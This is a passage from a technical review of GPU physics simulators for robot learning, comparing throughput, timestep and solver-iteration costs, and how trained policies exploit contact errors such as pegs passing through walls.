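In an independent check from 2026, Zhang and colleagues ran every simulator with a timestep of 0.01 s on an RTX 5070, a less powerful card than the RTX 4090, and reported the throughput of each at the largest number of environments it could handle. They tested the Franka arm with random targets and a stack of 27 cubes dropped onto the floor.

| Simulator | Franka: environments | Franka: physics steps per second | Cubes: environments | Cubes: physics steps per second |
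|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis | 131,072 | 11.1 million | 2,048 | 22,000 |
| MuJoCo Warp | 524,288 | 3.5 million | 2,048 | 166,000 |
| MJX-JAX | 524,288 | 1.9 million | 512 | 5,300 |
| Isaac Lab | 32,768 | 1.9 million | 4,096 | 472,000 |
| ManiSkill | 32,768 | 0.15 million | 4,096 | 74,000 |

Genesis was six times faster than Isaac Lab with the arm, but Isaac Lab was 21 times faster with the cubes. The release claim therefore holds fairly well for an arm on its own, even with random motion and self-collision, but not for a scene with many contacts. The cube test is more useful to someone who plans to train a robot to sort objects from a bin.

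The equal timestep makes this comparison fairer than most, but Zhang and colleagues don't report substeps or solver iterations. A simulator that does less solver work per step has an advantage in such a test, and its less accurate contacts don't count against it.

ManiSkill's *Performance Benchmarking* compares the simulator to Isaac Lab, which also uses PhysX. It matches the number of solver position iterations as closely as possible, along with other simulation settings, collision shapes and object sizes. It leaves out reward functions, plots FPS against the number of environments, and marks GPU memory use on the plots.

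Matching iteration counts makes sense between two simulators that share an engine, because an iteration involves the same kind of work in both. It would be meaningless between PhysX and MuJoCo, whose iterations do different things. ManiSkill's developers plan to add simulators based on other engines but say they are still working out how to do so fairly.

The only task so far is a cart balancing a pole. It involves no contact, so there is little for the solver to compute and the iteration count probably has little effect on speed. ManiSkill was faster than Isaac Lab in most of these tests. With the same number of environments, however, Zhang and colleagues found Isaac Lab 12 times faster for the Franka arm and 6 times faster for the cubes. Differences in the tasks, software versions and unreported solver settings could contribute to the conflicting results. ManiSkill's tests used Isaac Lab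 1.2.0 for camera images, while Zhang and colleagues used version 2.2.1.

Even with identical timesteps and similar iteration counts, two engines can differ in accuracy. *CENIC* (2025), a paper on an integrator that adjusts its own timestep, includes a simulation of Boston Dynamics' Spot robot falling to the ground. Over 3 s with a 1 ms timestep, MuJoCo's solver ran 7,613 iterations, or about 2.5 per step, and the robot sank up to 31 mm into the ground. With the same fixed timestep, CENIC's solver ran 9,056 iterations and the robot sank 6.4 mm. Most of the difference probably comes from how soft each engine makes its contacts by default, so adding solver iterations in MuJoCo wouldn't remove it.

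An alternative is to compare each simulator at the coarsest settings that keep an error, such as penetration, below a chosen limit. This requires testing a range of settings in each simulator, but it prevents a simulator from ranking higher just because it is less accurate.

### Measured slowdowns

A controlled sweep varies the timestep, substeps or solver iterations and keeps everything else the same. No published sweep appears to report training throughput figures for Isaac Gym, Isaac Lab, MJX-JAX, MuJoCo Warp, Newton or Genesis. The closest measurements come from other engines or from small numbers of scenes.

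| Test | Change | Increase in steps or iterations | Measured slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CENIC, objects and a dish rack, fixed timestep | Timestep from 0.02 s to 0.01 s | 2 times | 0.57 (faster) |
| CENIC, same scene | Timestep from 0.01 s to 0.002 s | 5 times | 4.2 |
| CENIC, same scene | Timestep from 0.002 s to 0.001 s | 2 times | 2.0 |
| Ta and colleagues, arm picking up small parts in Isaac Sim | From 120 to 180 steps per simulated second | 1.5 times | 1.8 |
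| Macklin and colleagues, chain of rigid bodies | From 100 to 500 iterations | 5 times | About 4.3 |
| Macklin and colleagues, same chain | From 100 iterations to 100 substeps of one iteration | Same number of iterations | About 1.5 |

The dish-rack sweep has the widest range of timesteps. A simulated arm repeats a recorded human demonstration, dropping thin objects into a bin and then tipping them onto a wire rack. The simulation runs on a CPU in the robotics toolkit Drake. At a timestep of 0.01 s, it ran at 180% of real time, but objects passed through one another or rattled. The visible errors disappeared only at 0.001 s, where the simulation ran at 21% of real time. Removing these errors took ten times as many steps and made the simulation 8.6 times slower.

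With the action rate fixed, the slowdown rule predicts that doubling the number of steps will slow a run by a factor between 1 and 2. Two rows in the table fall outside their predicted ranges. In the dish-rack test, shortening the timestep from 0.02 s to 0.01 s made the simulation faster. Large steps can leave objects deeply overlapping, and the solver may have needed many more iterations to separate them at 0.02 s. The other row is from Ta and colleagues, whose run times depended on more than the number of steps. A user who gets a result outside the expected range should look for the cause before trusting it. Common causes are a changed action rate, extra rendering, repeated compilation and a different number of contacts.

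The rows for iterations fit the rule better. Five times as many iterations made the rigid chain simulation take about 4.3 times as long, which suggests that solver iterations took up about 80% of the original run time. Another test in CENIC is consistent with this. In a scene with 20 spheres and cubes falling into a box, a stricter convergence tolerance increased the total number of iterations by 14% and the run time by about 11%.

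None of these tests include learning or thousands of parallel robots, so they don't show the wait for the slowest world in a batch.

Two other papers make similar comparisons but give their results only as charts. *CENIC* reports wall-clock times for MuJoCo, Isaac Sim, Genesis and Drake at timesteps of 1 ms and 10 ms, but it simulates one scene at a time, which puts the GPU simulators at a disadvantage. *Kamino* (2026), a paper on a GPU solver that is also available in Newton, plots throughput against the number of worlds for several solver configurations, and throughput levels off at a few thousand worlds. The best configuration for one of its robots combined a particular matrix factorization with sparse storage, so the configurations differ in their method of calculation as well as the amount.

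Users of the main GPU simulators therefore have to measure the slowdown. For the quadruped, five short runs would be enough for a first estimate: the original settings, half the timestep, twice the iterations, both changes together, and the original settings again. The combined run is useful because the two changes interact. With the illustrative timings and no learning, halving the timestep adds 7 ms to each control step and doubling the iterations adds 4 ms, but doing both adds 15 ms because the extra iterations also run in the extra physics steps.

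## Which exploits finer settings prevent, and which they leave

Finer physics is worth the slowdown only if it removes errors that would otherwise distort what the policy learns. A shorter timestep and a better-converged solver remove some of these errors. Others come from the robot model or the reward, and extra physics compute doesn't change those. In one case that researchers traced in detail, extra solver iterations made the error worse.

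### Numerical error and modelling error

A simulation starts from a model, which consists of the equations of motion and numbers such as masses, friction coefficients and motor strengths. The engine then solves the model approximately. The error in a simulated motion therefore has two parts:

total error = (simulated motion − exact solution of the model) + (exact solution of the model − real motion)

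Numerical error shrinks as the timestep gets shorter and the solver converges, but modelling error stays the same, because even an exact solution will be wrong if, for example, it uses the wrong friction coefficient.

A policy's sim-to-real gap can also be split into numerical error and modelling error. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025) defines this gap as the policy's score in simulation minus its score in reality. Suppose a policy inserts a peg in 95% of trials at its training settings, 60% with much finer physics, and 50% on a real robot. About 35 points of the 45-point gap then come from numerical error and the other 10 from modelling error.

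The two errors can also partly cancel. A long timestep may add artificial damping that makes up for damping missing from the model, and a shorter timestep would then widen the gap between simulation and reality. But *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) warns that solver artifacts can amplify existing modelling errors. In some setups, changing the timestep also changes the simulated motor. The motor network that Rudin and colleagues used for ANYmal imitates a controller that runs at fixed intervals, and their timestep was limited because this network became unstable, although the simulation itself remained stable.

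| Error | How a policy could profit | Effect of a shorter timestep | Effect of more iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap left by an unconverged solver | Pushes a part through a wall instead of around it | Usually reduces it | Reduces it |
| Tunnelling, where a body crosses a thin barrier between two updates | Takes a shortcut | Makes it rarer | None |
| Energy gained at contact | Jumps or runs with energy the motors did not supply | Usually reduces it | Depends on the cause |
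| Stretched joints | Reaches further than the real mechanism | Reduces it | Reduces it |
| Contacts that are soft by design | Presses into a surface | None unless the user also stiffens the contact | None |
| False contacts from collision detection | Gets an object thrown towards the goal | Can make it more violent | Can make it more violent |
| Wrong friction, mass or motor model | Relies on grip or torque that the real robot lacks | None | None |
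| Collision shapes that don't match the objects | Grips or slips through places that differ on the real object | None | None |
| Flawed reward or missing boundary | Earns reward without doing the task | None | None |

### How a numerical error earns reward

**Penetration** is most useful to a policy when the task is hard because the parts fit tightly. The reward for inserting a peg usually depends on how deep the peg goes. If the simulator lets the peg sink a few millimetres into the wall of the hole, the policy can collect that reward without aligning the peg.

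Overlap can also turn a poor grasp into a firm one. *Midas* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) simulated a gripper picking up a cup with walls about 2 mm thick. In the Bullet physics engine, one jaw passed through the wall, and the cup stayed stuck to the gripper when the jaws opened. This counted as a failure because the task was to put the cup down, but if only lifting had been rewarded, it would have scored as a very secure grasp.

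Tunnelling depends on speed, size and timestep. A bead 4 mm across has to travel at least 6 mm in one step to clear a 2 mm wall. That takes a speed of at least 0.72 m/s at a timestep of 1/120 s, or 3 m/s at 0.002 s. A policy rewarded for getting an object to the other side could learn to throw it fast enough to pass through the wall.

**Energy gain** can come from the way an engine integrates a collision. Without gravity or damping, a ball that hits a springy floor should leave as fast as it arrived. By default, MuJoCo updates the velocity first and then uses it to update the position. With this method, if the contact should last about four and a half timesteps, the ball leaves up to 6% faster or slower than it arrived, depending on when within a timestep it first touches the floor. A 6% gain in speed is about a 12% gain in energy. Halving the timestep cuts the speed error to about 1%.

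A robot that could time its landings to a fraction of a timestep could gain a little energy at every bounce. Damping in the contact hides much of this effect but doesn't remove the error. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025) demonstrates such errors in MuJoCo by throwing simple shapes onto a surface, and uses a toy example to show that smaller steps reduce them. It also offers an integrator that shortens its steps only around a contact, which takes less computation than using short steps throughout. In a test with 20 parallel copies of a falling ball, each copy shortened its steps at its own moment of impact.

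**Stretched joints** extend a robot's reach or stride. In Isaac Gym and MuJoCo, the risk is mostly limited to closed loops, such as the linkages in some grippers and legs, and to objects fastened to the robot by a constraint. A policy rewarded for touching a distant object might pull on such a connection until it stretches far enough to reach the target.

Learning algorithms find errors like these so reliably that developers have used them for testing. Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues (2020) ran several learning agents on every task in the *dm_control* benchmark suite and revised each task until the physics was stable and no agent could exploit it.

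### Pegs that pass through walls

The clearest measurement of a policy exploiting penetration comes from Midas, a simulator that prevents penetration entirely. It adds an energy barrier between nearby surfaces and checks for collisions along the path of every move.

Chen and colleagues trained a gripper to lower a cylinder with a radius of 35 mm into a container with an inner radius of 40 mm. The policy earned reward for moving the cylinder downwards inside the container, and a bonus of 100 to 200 points for reaching the target depth, which was larger if it got there sooner. The reward did not penalize passing through the wall. They trained one policy in Midas and another in Bullet with the same learning setup.

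After about 20 training iterations, the Midas policy succeeded in over 90% of tests and the Bullet policy in about 75%. The clearance was 5 mm, so any cylinder more than 5 mm off centre must overlap the container. In 200 tests run after 30 iterations, the cylinder ended within that limit in every successful Midas test, but outside it in 95% of the successful Bullet tests. If the Bullet policy was still succeeding in about 75% of tests, only about 4% of all its tests ended in a physically possible insertion.

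The comparison changes the whole engine, so it doesn't show how much of the overlap a shorter timestep or more iterations in Bullet would have removed. Finer settings would probably not have fixed Bullet's failures on a harder version of the task, because its collision shapes were too large. With a cylinder of 39 mm radius and a clearance of 1 mm, the Midas policy succeeded in 85% of 100 tests and the Bullet policy in 2%. PyBullet, the Python version of Bullet, used a fixed collision margin of 1 mm around objects, as large as the clearance. In a separate test, it could not fit a 9 mm beam into a 10 mm notch.

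Another way to deal with penetration is to stop rewarding it. In *IndustReal*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated arm in Isaac Gym to insert pegs into holes with a clearance of 0.5–0.6 mm. They ran the physics at 120 steps per second, the highest rate they considered practical with their compute, and the policy at 60 actions per second. For each episode, a GPU routine sampled 1,000 points on or inside the peg and measured how far the deepest one penetrated the socket.

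They compared four ways of using this measurement in training:

- ignoring it
- discarding every episode with more than 1 mm of overlap
- reducing an episode's reward as the overlap grew
- discarding the worst episodes and reducing the reward of the rest

They tested each policy 1,000 times with each of five random seeds. Only the combined method got above 40% success, and it reached 84.9–87.6%, depending on how much overlap they allowed in a successful insertion.

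The policy that ignored overlap did badly even when every success counted, so unlike the Bullet policy in *Midas*, it didn't earn a high score through the exploit. Penetration seems to have made the task harder to learn, perhaps because rewards from impossible motions misdirected the policy's training. It is unclear why neither half of the method worked alone. Measuring overlap adds no physics steps, which makes the method attractive to users with limited compute.

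### Exploits that finer physics would leave

A hide-and-seek experiment by Baker and colleagues (2020) produced both kinds of exploit in one environment. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes it along with 25 other cases of unexpected machine behaviour. Two teams of agents trained in MuJoCo, in a playground with movable blocks, ramps and walls. The hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and the seekers for finding them.

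The playground had no edge in early versions, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The developers fixed this by adding boundary walls and a penalty for leaving the area. Later, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. Agents could apply a force to themselves whether or not they were standing on the ground, so the seekers could drive the box from on top of it. An exact solution of the same equations would still allow both exploits.

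The hiders also learned to push a ramp into a corner of the playground at the right angle to send it through the wall, where the seekers could no longer use it. This was a contact error, so finer physics could more plausibly have prevented it. But MuJoCo's contacts are soft by design, and more solver iterations would not have made the wall harder. A shorter timestep would have allowed stiffer contacts, because MuJoCo requires a contact's time constant to be at least two physics steps, but the developers would also have had to change the stiffness. Dharna and colleagues don't describe a rerun with different settings, so it is unknown whether stiffer contacts would have stopped the exploit.

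In another of their cases, researchers removed the rule that normally ends a simulated humanoid's episode when its torso drops too low. They were searching for unusual ways to walk, and the robot learned to fall over and push itself along with its hips, with its feet almost never touching the ground. A shorter timestep wouldn't prevent this, because the rule would still be missing.

### When more solver iterations make the error worse

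In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how individual physics settings affect a contact error. Their tool, SimuGuard, records every physics step of a benchmark episode and can replay the same robot commands with one simulation parameter changed. It flags contact artifacts, in which an object suddenly moves faster than gravity or the robot's touch can explain.

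In one episode of the RoboTwin benchmark, which runs on PhysX, a robot placed a can in a basket and let go. Within one 4 ms physics step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s with no part of the robot touching it. The can flew out, and the benchmark recorded a failure. On five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of the 44 failures by the robot model LingBot-VA contained a simulation artifact.

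Zhou and colleagues replayed failed episodes, changing one setting 0.1 s before the first artifact. The table shows how many then succeeded and the object's median peak speed across all replayed episodes that had contained an artifact.

| Change | Can in basket: failures that then succeeded | Can: peak speed | Three stacked bowls: failures that then succeeded | Bowls: peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
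| Contact offset of 1 mm instead of 10 mm | 19 of 21 | 0.91 m/s | 4 of 12 | 2.50 m/s |
| Separation speed capped at 1 m/s | 18 of 21 | 1.39 m/s | 7 of 12 | 0.65 m/s |
| Object mass of 100 g | 14 of 21 | 3.72 m/s | 5 of 12 | 2.12 m/s |
| 32 position and 8 velocity iterations instead of 10 and 1 | 12 of 21 | 11.20 m/s | 4 of 12 | 7.00 m/s |

The extra iterations rescued some episodes but left the objects moving fastest. In a separate test without a robot, Zhou and colleagues placed the can at 300 positions in and around the basket, most of them overlapping it. PhysX ejected the can from 91% of the positions at a median speed of 8.77 m/s with the benchmark's settings, and from 90% at 16.78 m/s with the extra iterations. Capping the separation speed at 0.1 m/s stopped all the ejections.

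The cause in the recorded episodes was a fixed threshold in the collision detection of PhysX 5.3.1. For small pieces of a thin wall, the engine could report a deep overlap between objects that weren't touching. The median reported overlap between can and basket was 21.5 mm, but in the episodes Zhou and colleagues traced, the two pieces were typically 15 mm apart. The solver then tried to remove the overlap within one step, which takes a speed of 21.5 mm / 4 ms = 5.4 m/s. More iterations probably make this mistaken correction more complete. Zhou and colleagues didn't vary the timestep, but by the same arithmetic, halving it would double the speed to 10.8 m/s.

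Using a smaller threshold, as newer versions of PhysX already do, fixed the problem. LingBot-VA then succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 before, and episodes with artifacts fell from 12 to zero.

These artifacts are solver and collision errors that the policies were not exploiting. They mostly spoiled correct placements, including those in the benchmark's own scripted demonstrations. But LingBot-VA still succeeded in 19 episodes with an artifact, sometimes because the can landed back in the basket. Ten of those successes became failures when Zhou and colleagues replayed them with a speed cap. Reinforcement learning in this simulator would have rewarded such accidental successes like any others.

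Real contacts can also cause violent ejections. In another test, a heavy cube landed on a light one in PhysX with a timestep of 2 ms. The two overlapped by up to 32 mm, and the light cube shot out at 63 m/s, nearly five times the speed that free fall could explain. In MuJoCo, no cube in the same scene exceeded 3.2 m/s. The overlap in PhysX was real, so the smaller threshold made no difference. Substeps have the greatest advantage over iterations when mass ratios are large, so a shorter timestep is worth trying here, preferably with a cap on the separation speed.

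But a cap can have side effects. When Zhou and colleagues kept the 1 m/s cap on for whole episodes, LingBot-VA's success rate on one basket task fell from 90% to 50%.

In their replays, every setting change made from the first physics step turned some failures without an artifact into successes, because small early differences grow into different outcomes. A single rescued episode therefore proves little, and a refinement test, which reruns a trained policy with finer physics, has to compare success rates over many episodes.

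### The case for coarse physics with randomization

MuJoCo's developers advise running only as many solver iterations as stability requires. This advice assumes that accurate forces matter little when domain randomization already adds noise to the physics, and that assumption has a good deal of support.

Numerical error is often small compared with uncertainty about the real robot. Suppose the friction coefficient of a real floor could be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.0, while an unconverged solver gets the friction force wrong by 3%. A policy that works over that whole range must handle much larger differences than the solver introduces.

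Randomization has also worked on real hardware. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a policy entirely in simulation with randomized dynamics. A real arm running the policy reliably pushed an object to a target despite significant calibration errors.

Some numerical errors behave like noise. In the bouncing ball example, the speed error ranges from −6% to +6% but averages only about 0.2% over all possible landing times. A policy that can't time its landings to within a fraction of a timestep gains almost nothing from this error, and randomizing masses and starting positions makes that timing harder.

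A policy that relied heavily on one engine's numerical errors should fail in another engine. *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?* (2020) finds that policies generalize well in most cases, although this depends on the task. *PhySA* (2026), a paper on rewards for humanoid walking, moved a policy to Isaac Lab with the same robot body and task. The smoothness of its motion changed by 2.2%, which was within the noise.

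The compute saved on physics can also go towards more varied training. In the quadruped example, halving the timestep makes a run take 1.7 times as long. Training for that long at the original timestep would give the policy 70% more samples, covering more combinations of friction, mass and terrain.

### What randomization misses

Randomization discourages an exploit only if it stops the exploit from working in some of the simulated copies. Suppose honest behaviour earns 80 points per episode. An exploit earns 100 points in copies where it works and 20 where it fails. If it works in a share w of the copies, the policy does better on average by using it whenever

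100w + 20(1 − w) > 80

which means w > 0.75.

If the friction coefficient varies evenly from 0.5 to 1.0 across the simulated copies, an exploit that needs friction above 0.8 works in 40% of them. It earns 52 points on average, so training should steer the policy away from it. But if a wall yields by 5 mm under pressure in every copy, whatever the friction, the exploit works everywhere and earns 100 points. Randomizing friction more widely wouldn't help, because all the copies share the timestep and solver settings that cause the error.

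The Bullet policy in *Midas* is a small example of the second case. It learned to push the cylinder through the wall even though the cylinder started each episode in a random position. Randomizing the start changed the cylinder's path to the wall but not how easily it could pass through. Chen and colleagues didn't randomize friction or mass, so this isn't a full test of domain randomization.

A policy may also be able to tell which copy of the simulation it is in. Peng and colleagues found that training on randomized dynamics produced policies that adapt to the dynamics they encounter. This helps on a real robot, but in simulation it could let a policy use an exploit where it works and do the task as intended elsewhere. In the friction example, such a policy would average 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 80 = 88 points, more than the 80 for always doing the task as intended.

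One remedy is to train in several simulators at once, as *PolySim* (2025) does for humanoid policies. *PolySim* argues that a policy trained in one simulator inherits that simulator's built-in assumptions, which randomizing parameters does not remove. Its theoretical analysis gives a tighter upper bound on this bias when training mixes simulators, but a tighter bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error. Simulators can also share a weakness, and nearly all of them detect contacts only at discrete moments. Training in several simulators also takes more work to set up than shortening one timestep.

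MuJoCo's advice is therefore reasonable for a task like walking on flat ground, where the main uncertainties are friction, mass and motor strength, and a small contact error gives the policy little advantage. It is much riskier for inserting pegs, grasping thin objects or handling heavy loads on light parts, where a consistent error of a few millimetres can decide whether the policy earns the reward.

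### Evidence from real robots

The benefit of finer physics is less well measured than the slowdown it causes. No published experiment appears to train policies at several timesteps or iteration counts and then compare them on a real robot, which would show directly whether the benefit justifies the slowdown. Ta and colleagues varied the timestep, but they compared the paths of simulated parts only with those from a finer simulation.

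*PhySA* contains one of the few controlled changes of timestep with a learned policy. It changed only the integration step and kept the number of actions per second the same. The spikes in joint acceleration at each contact averaged out with five substeps per physics step, but dominated the smoothness term with coarser steps, though the reward still favoured the same behaviour. Total reward may therefore differ between two timesteps because of how smoothness is measured, so success rate is a safer basis for comparison.

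On a real arm, Tang and colleagues' policies completed 100 of 120 insertions, and 107 of 120 full sequences of picking up, moving and inserting a part. The policies transferred without dynamics randomization, using a fairly coarse 120 steps per second and a penalty for overlap in training. But every policy they tested on the arm was trained with the penalty, so how much of the success came from avoiding overlap is unknown.

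Most of the difference Tang and colleagues found between simulation and reality was modelling error, caused by joint friction and imperfect gravity compensation, but part of it may have been numerical. The policies at first stopped short of their targets, and removing artificial friction and damping from the simulation helped. Tang and colleagues note that developers often add such damping to keep a simulation stable, without checking it against the real robot. A shorter timestep can make the damping unnecessary, a benefit that a test that measures only penetration would miss.

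The timing of motor commands can matter more than the timestep or the number of solver iterations. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* lists an assembly task in which real-world success was 50% with a model of timing noise and interpolation, and zero without it. It also lists a manipulation test in which changing the contact engine roughly tripled the error in an object's position, from 45 to 134. Changing the engine alters both the model and the numerical method, so the increase can't be attributed to solver accuracy alone.

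In tests by Zhou and colleagues, five robot models ranked in the same order in the repaired version of PhysX as on a real robot, but not in the original version, though the success rates of the top two were too close to separate reliably. On another benchmark, RoboDojo, removing episodes with artifacts left the correlation between simulated and real success at 0.81 across eight models.

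## Settings that practitioners use

Most published training setups advance the physics by between 0.004 s and 1/60 s per step. Solver work varies far more. In PhysX, position iterations range from 4 for walking robots to 192 for tight assembly. Authors who explain their choices usually cite speed, stability or the real robot's hardware, and almost never mention simulator exploitation.

These values are not equally good evidence of what practitioners use. A default applies when the user sets nothing, and the simulator's developers may never have trained a robot with it. An example in the documentation mainly shows how to write a configuration file. A task value comes from a setup that someone built for a particular robot and task.

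### Isaac Gym in 2021

Much of the later work started from the task values that Makoviychuk and colleagues published with Isaac Gym. The last column assumes Isaac Gym's default of four position iterations per physics step.

| Task | Physics timestep | Control step | Physics steps per action | Solver iterations per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm stacking cubes | 1/60 s | 1/60 s | 1 | 240 |
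| Ant, Humanoid, Shadow Hand (standard) | 1/120 s | 1/60 s | 2 | 480 |
| Shadow Hand (OpenAI variant), Allegro Hand | 1/120 s | 1/20 s | 6 | 480 |
| Ingenuity helicopter | 1/200 s | 1/100 s | 2 | 800 |
| ANYmal quadruped, TriFinger hand | 1/200 s | 1/50 s | 4 | 800 |

Makoviychuk and colleagues give no reasons for these timesteps. They transferred policies to real hardware for only two robots, ANYmal and TriFinger, and both share the shortest timestep with the helicopter. That may be a coincidence, but accurate physics matters more when a policy has to run on a real robot.

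The arm has the longest timestep, 1/60 s, even though it has to grasp objects. A gripper moving at 0.2 m/s travels 3.3 mm in that time, well within Isaac Gym's default contact margin, so slow movement may have made this timestep workable. The arm also trained with 16,384 environments, compared with 4,096 for ANYmal and the helicopter.

### Why ANYmal runs at 0.005 s

Rudin and colleagues wanted the longest timestep possible, because every extra physics step adds computation. Their policy acted at 50 Hz, and the simulation needed several physics steps per action to stay stable. They settled on a timestep of 0.005 s, or four steps per action. The limit came from the neural network that imitates ANYmal's motors, which became unstable at longer timesteps, rather than from the physics engine.

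The paper says that the timestep could not be "smaller" than 0.005 s, but it almost certainly means "larger", because the aim was to reduce the number of steps, which takes a larger timestep. The literal reading isn't impossible, since the network imitates a controller that runs at fixed intervals, and it might work poorly at any other interval. But a lower limit would not have ruled out a larger timestep to save computation.

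If the physics alone would have been stable at 0.01 s, the motor network doubled the number of physics steps. In the earlier quadruped example, halving that number would cut training time by 35%. Rudin and colleagues removed the motor network when they trained the Unitree A1, another quadruped, but they don't report a separate timestep for it.

### Later settings by task

Many of the newer values come from configuration files, which rarely include reasons:

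- mjlab's *Environment Configuration* covers a task in which a legged robot follows speed commands.
- MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.isaacsim_envs.a1_walking*, part of a reinforcement-learning library, trains the Unitree A1 in Isaac Sim.
- The documentation of MotrixSim, another simulator, includes a model of the Unitree Go2 quadruped with settings for MJX.
- Genesis's own examples from late 2024 use two substeps for a robot dog and four for manipulation.

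Narang, Storey and colleagues (2022) developed *Factory*, a set of simulation methods and training tasks for assembling tight-fitting parts such as nuts and bolts. NVIDIA later added a version to Isaac Lab, and the table gives that version's settings as of 2025.

| Task | Setup | Physics timestep | Steps per action | Iterations | Environments | Kind of value | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
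| Legged | Rudin and colleagues, ANYmal | 0.005 s | 4 | – | 4,096 | Task | Fewest steps that kept the motor network stable |
| Legged | MushroomRL, A1 | 0.005 s | 4 | 4 position, 0 velocity | – | Task | – |
| Legged | MotrixSim, Go2 | 0.004 s | – | 1 solver, 5 line-search | – | Model file | – |
| Legged | Genesis, robot dog | 0.01 s (0.02 s in 2 substeps) | 2 | – | – | Example | – |
| Legged and humanoid | mjlab, speed commands | 0.005 s | 4 | 10 solver, 20 line-search | 4,096 for the G1 humanoid | Task | Stability against speed |
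| Grasping | *MuJoCo Playground*, Franka arm with camera | 0.005 s | 10 | – | 1,024 | Task | More physics per network update |
| Grasping | RoboTwin benchmark | 0.004 s | – | 10 position, 1 velocity | – | Benchmark | – |
| Tight assembly | Tang and colleagues, pegs | 1/120 s | 2 | – | – | Task | Finest rate their compute allowed |
| Tight assembly | *Factory* in Isaac Lab | 1/120 s | 8 | 192 position, 1 velocity | 128 | Task | Preventing overlap between parts |

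Four physics steps of 0.005 s per action have become something of a convention. *Run and Understand a Sample Robot Simulation with Isaac Sim*, a tutorial from the chip designer Arm, uses the same combination for an Isaac Lab task with 1,024 environments by default. None of the newer setups' developers give ANYmal's motor network as the reason, and mjlab runs on a different physics engine. They may have inherited the values without looking for the limit on their own robots. But 0.005 s also divides evenly into the control step of a 50 Hz policy, so some may have chosen it independently.

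The Genesis example simulates a robot dog with physics steps twice as long, which suggests that 0.005 s is not a hard limit for quadrupeds. The comparison isn't conclusive, because Genesis has a different solver and the example doesn't include ANYmal's motor network.

In mjlab, a user who changes only the timestep can accidentally change how often the policy acts. The default timestep is 0.002 s, and the default decimation is 4. A user who restores the default timestep in the speed-command task but leaves the decimation alone gets a policy that acts at 125 Hz instead of 50 Hz. *mjlab* (Zakka, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how users can override the timestep with a single command-line flag. mjlab also scales every reward by the length of the control step, so that total reward doesn't depend on the simulation frequency. This is useful for comparing settings, but it means users can't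 detect the accidental change in action rate from the total reward.

### MuJoCo limits far below the defaults

In MuJoCo-based setups, tasks typically use much lower iteration limits than the defaults. With MuJoCo Warp, both mjlab and Isaac Lab allow up to 100 solver iterations and 50 line-search iterations by default. The last column of the table multiplies the two limits by the number of physics steps per simulated second.

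| Setup | Kind of value | Physics timestep | Solver limit | Line-search limit | Most line-search iterations per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mjlab | Default | 0.002 s | 100 | 50 | 2,500,000 |
| Isaac Lab with MuJoCo Warp | Example | 1/120 s | 100 (default) | 10 | 120,000 |
| mjlab, speed commands | Task | 0.005 s | 10 | 20 | 40,000 |
| *MuJoCo Playground*, pendulum | Task | 0.01 s | 4 | 8 | 3,200 |
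| *MuJoCo Playground*, two-legged walker | Task | 0.005 s | 2 | 5 | 2,000 |
| MotrixSim, Go2 | Model file | 0.004 s | 1 | 5 | 1,250 |

The mjlab task allows about one-sixtieth of the solver work that mjlab's defaults allow. The difference in computing time is probably much smaller, because MuJoCo Warp can stop once every world has converged. Models for MJX-JAX have the lowest limits. That engine's line search always runs to its limit, so its users have a stronger reason to reduce the limits. The higher limits in mjlab and Isaac Lab don't show that their physics is more accurate.

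*MuJoCo Playground* includes settings for a suite of simple simulated tasks and describes its changes as modifications for performance. Its limits on solver and line-search iterations are all far below the defaults, and they don't consistently follow the amount of contact. Balancing a pole on a cart, which involves no contact, has limits of 1 solver iteration and 4 line-search iterations. A hopping robot and a running "cheetah", whose feet repeatedly strike the ground, have limits of 4 and 8, but so does the pendulum, which touches nothing. The two-legged walker has limits of only 2 and 5.

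Collision shapes may also influence the iteration limit. MotrixSim also includes a model of the Unitree Go1, a similar quadruped, with full collision shapes. It uses the same 0.004 s timestep as the Go2 model but allows up to 50 solver iterations instead of one. Neither file includes a reason, and 50 may simply be a cautious limit, but the solver has to handle more changing contacts when a robot's legs and body can touch the ground.

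Copying the Isaac Lab example to another robot would also be risky because it reserves only 35 constraint rows per environment, enough for eight frictional contacts with pyramidal cones. The mjlab task on rough terrain reserves 1,500. Isaac Lab's developers present the example as an illustration of the settings and recommend a low line-search limit for performance.

### Tight contact raises the iteration count more than the step rate

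Both assembly setups, Tang and colleagues' and the Isaac Lab version of *Factory*, use a timestep of 1/120 s, which is longer than most of the walking robots use, even though a few millimetres of overlap can ruin an assembly task. *Factory* gets its accuracy from the solver instead, with 192 position iterations that a comment in its configuration describes as important for avoiding interpenetration.

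With PhysX's TGS solver, 192 iterations divide a timestep of 1/120 s into slices of 0.043 ms, whereas four iterations would give slices of 2.1 ms. The solver makes 23,040 passes per simulated second, 48 times as many as in the Ant and Humanoid tasks with Isaac Gym's default. Keeping four iterations and shortening the timestep to reach the same slice length would require collision detection 48 times as often, which would be especially slow for threaded parts. *Factory* represents their detailed surfaces with signed distance fields, which store the distance from points in space to the nearest surface, and then merges many of the resulting contacts into a smaller set.

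This agrees with the earlier analysis of TGS, in which extra iterations were usually the better first choice. Tight assembly can also greatly reduce parallelism. The Isaac Lab version runs 128 environments by default, 32 times fewer than a typical walking setup. Contact memory and computing time are probably two of the reasons.

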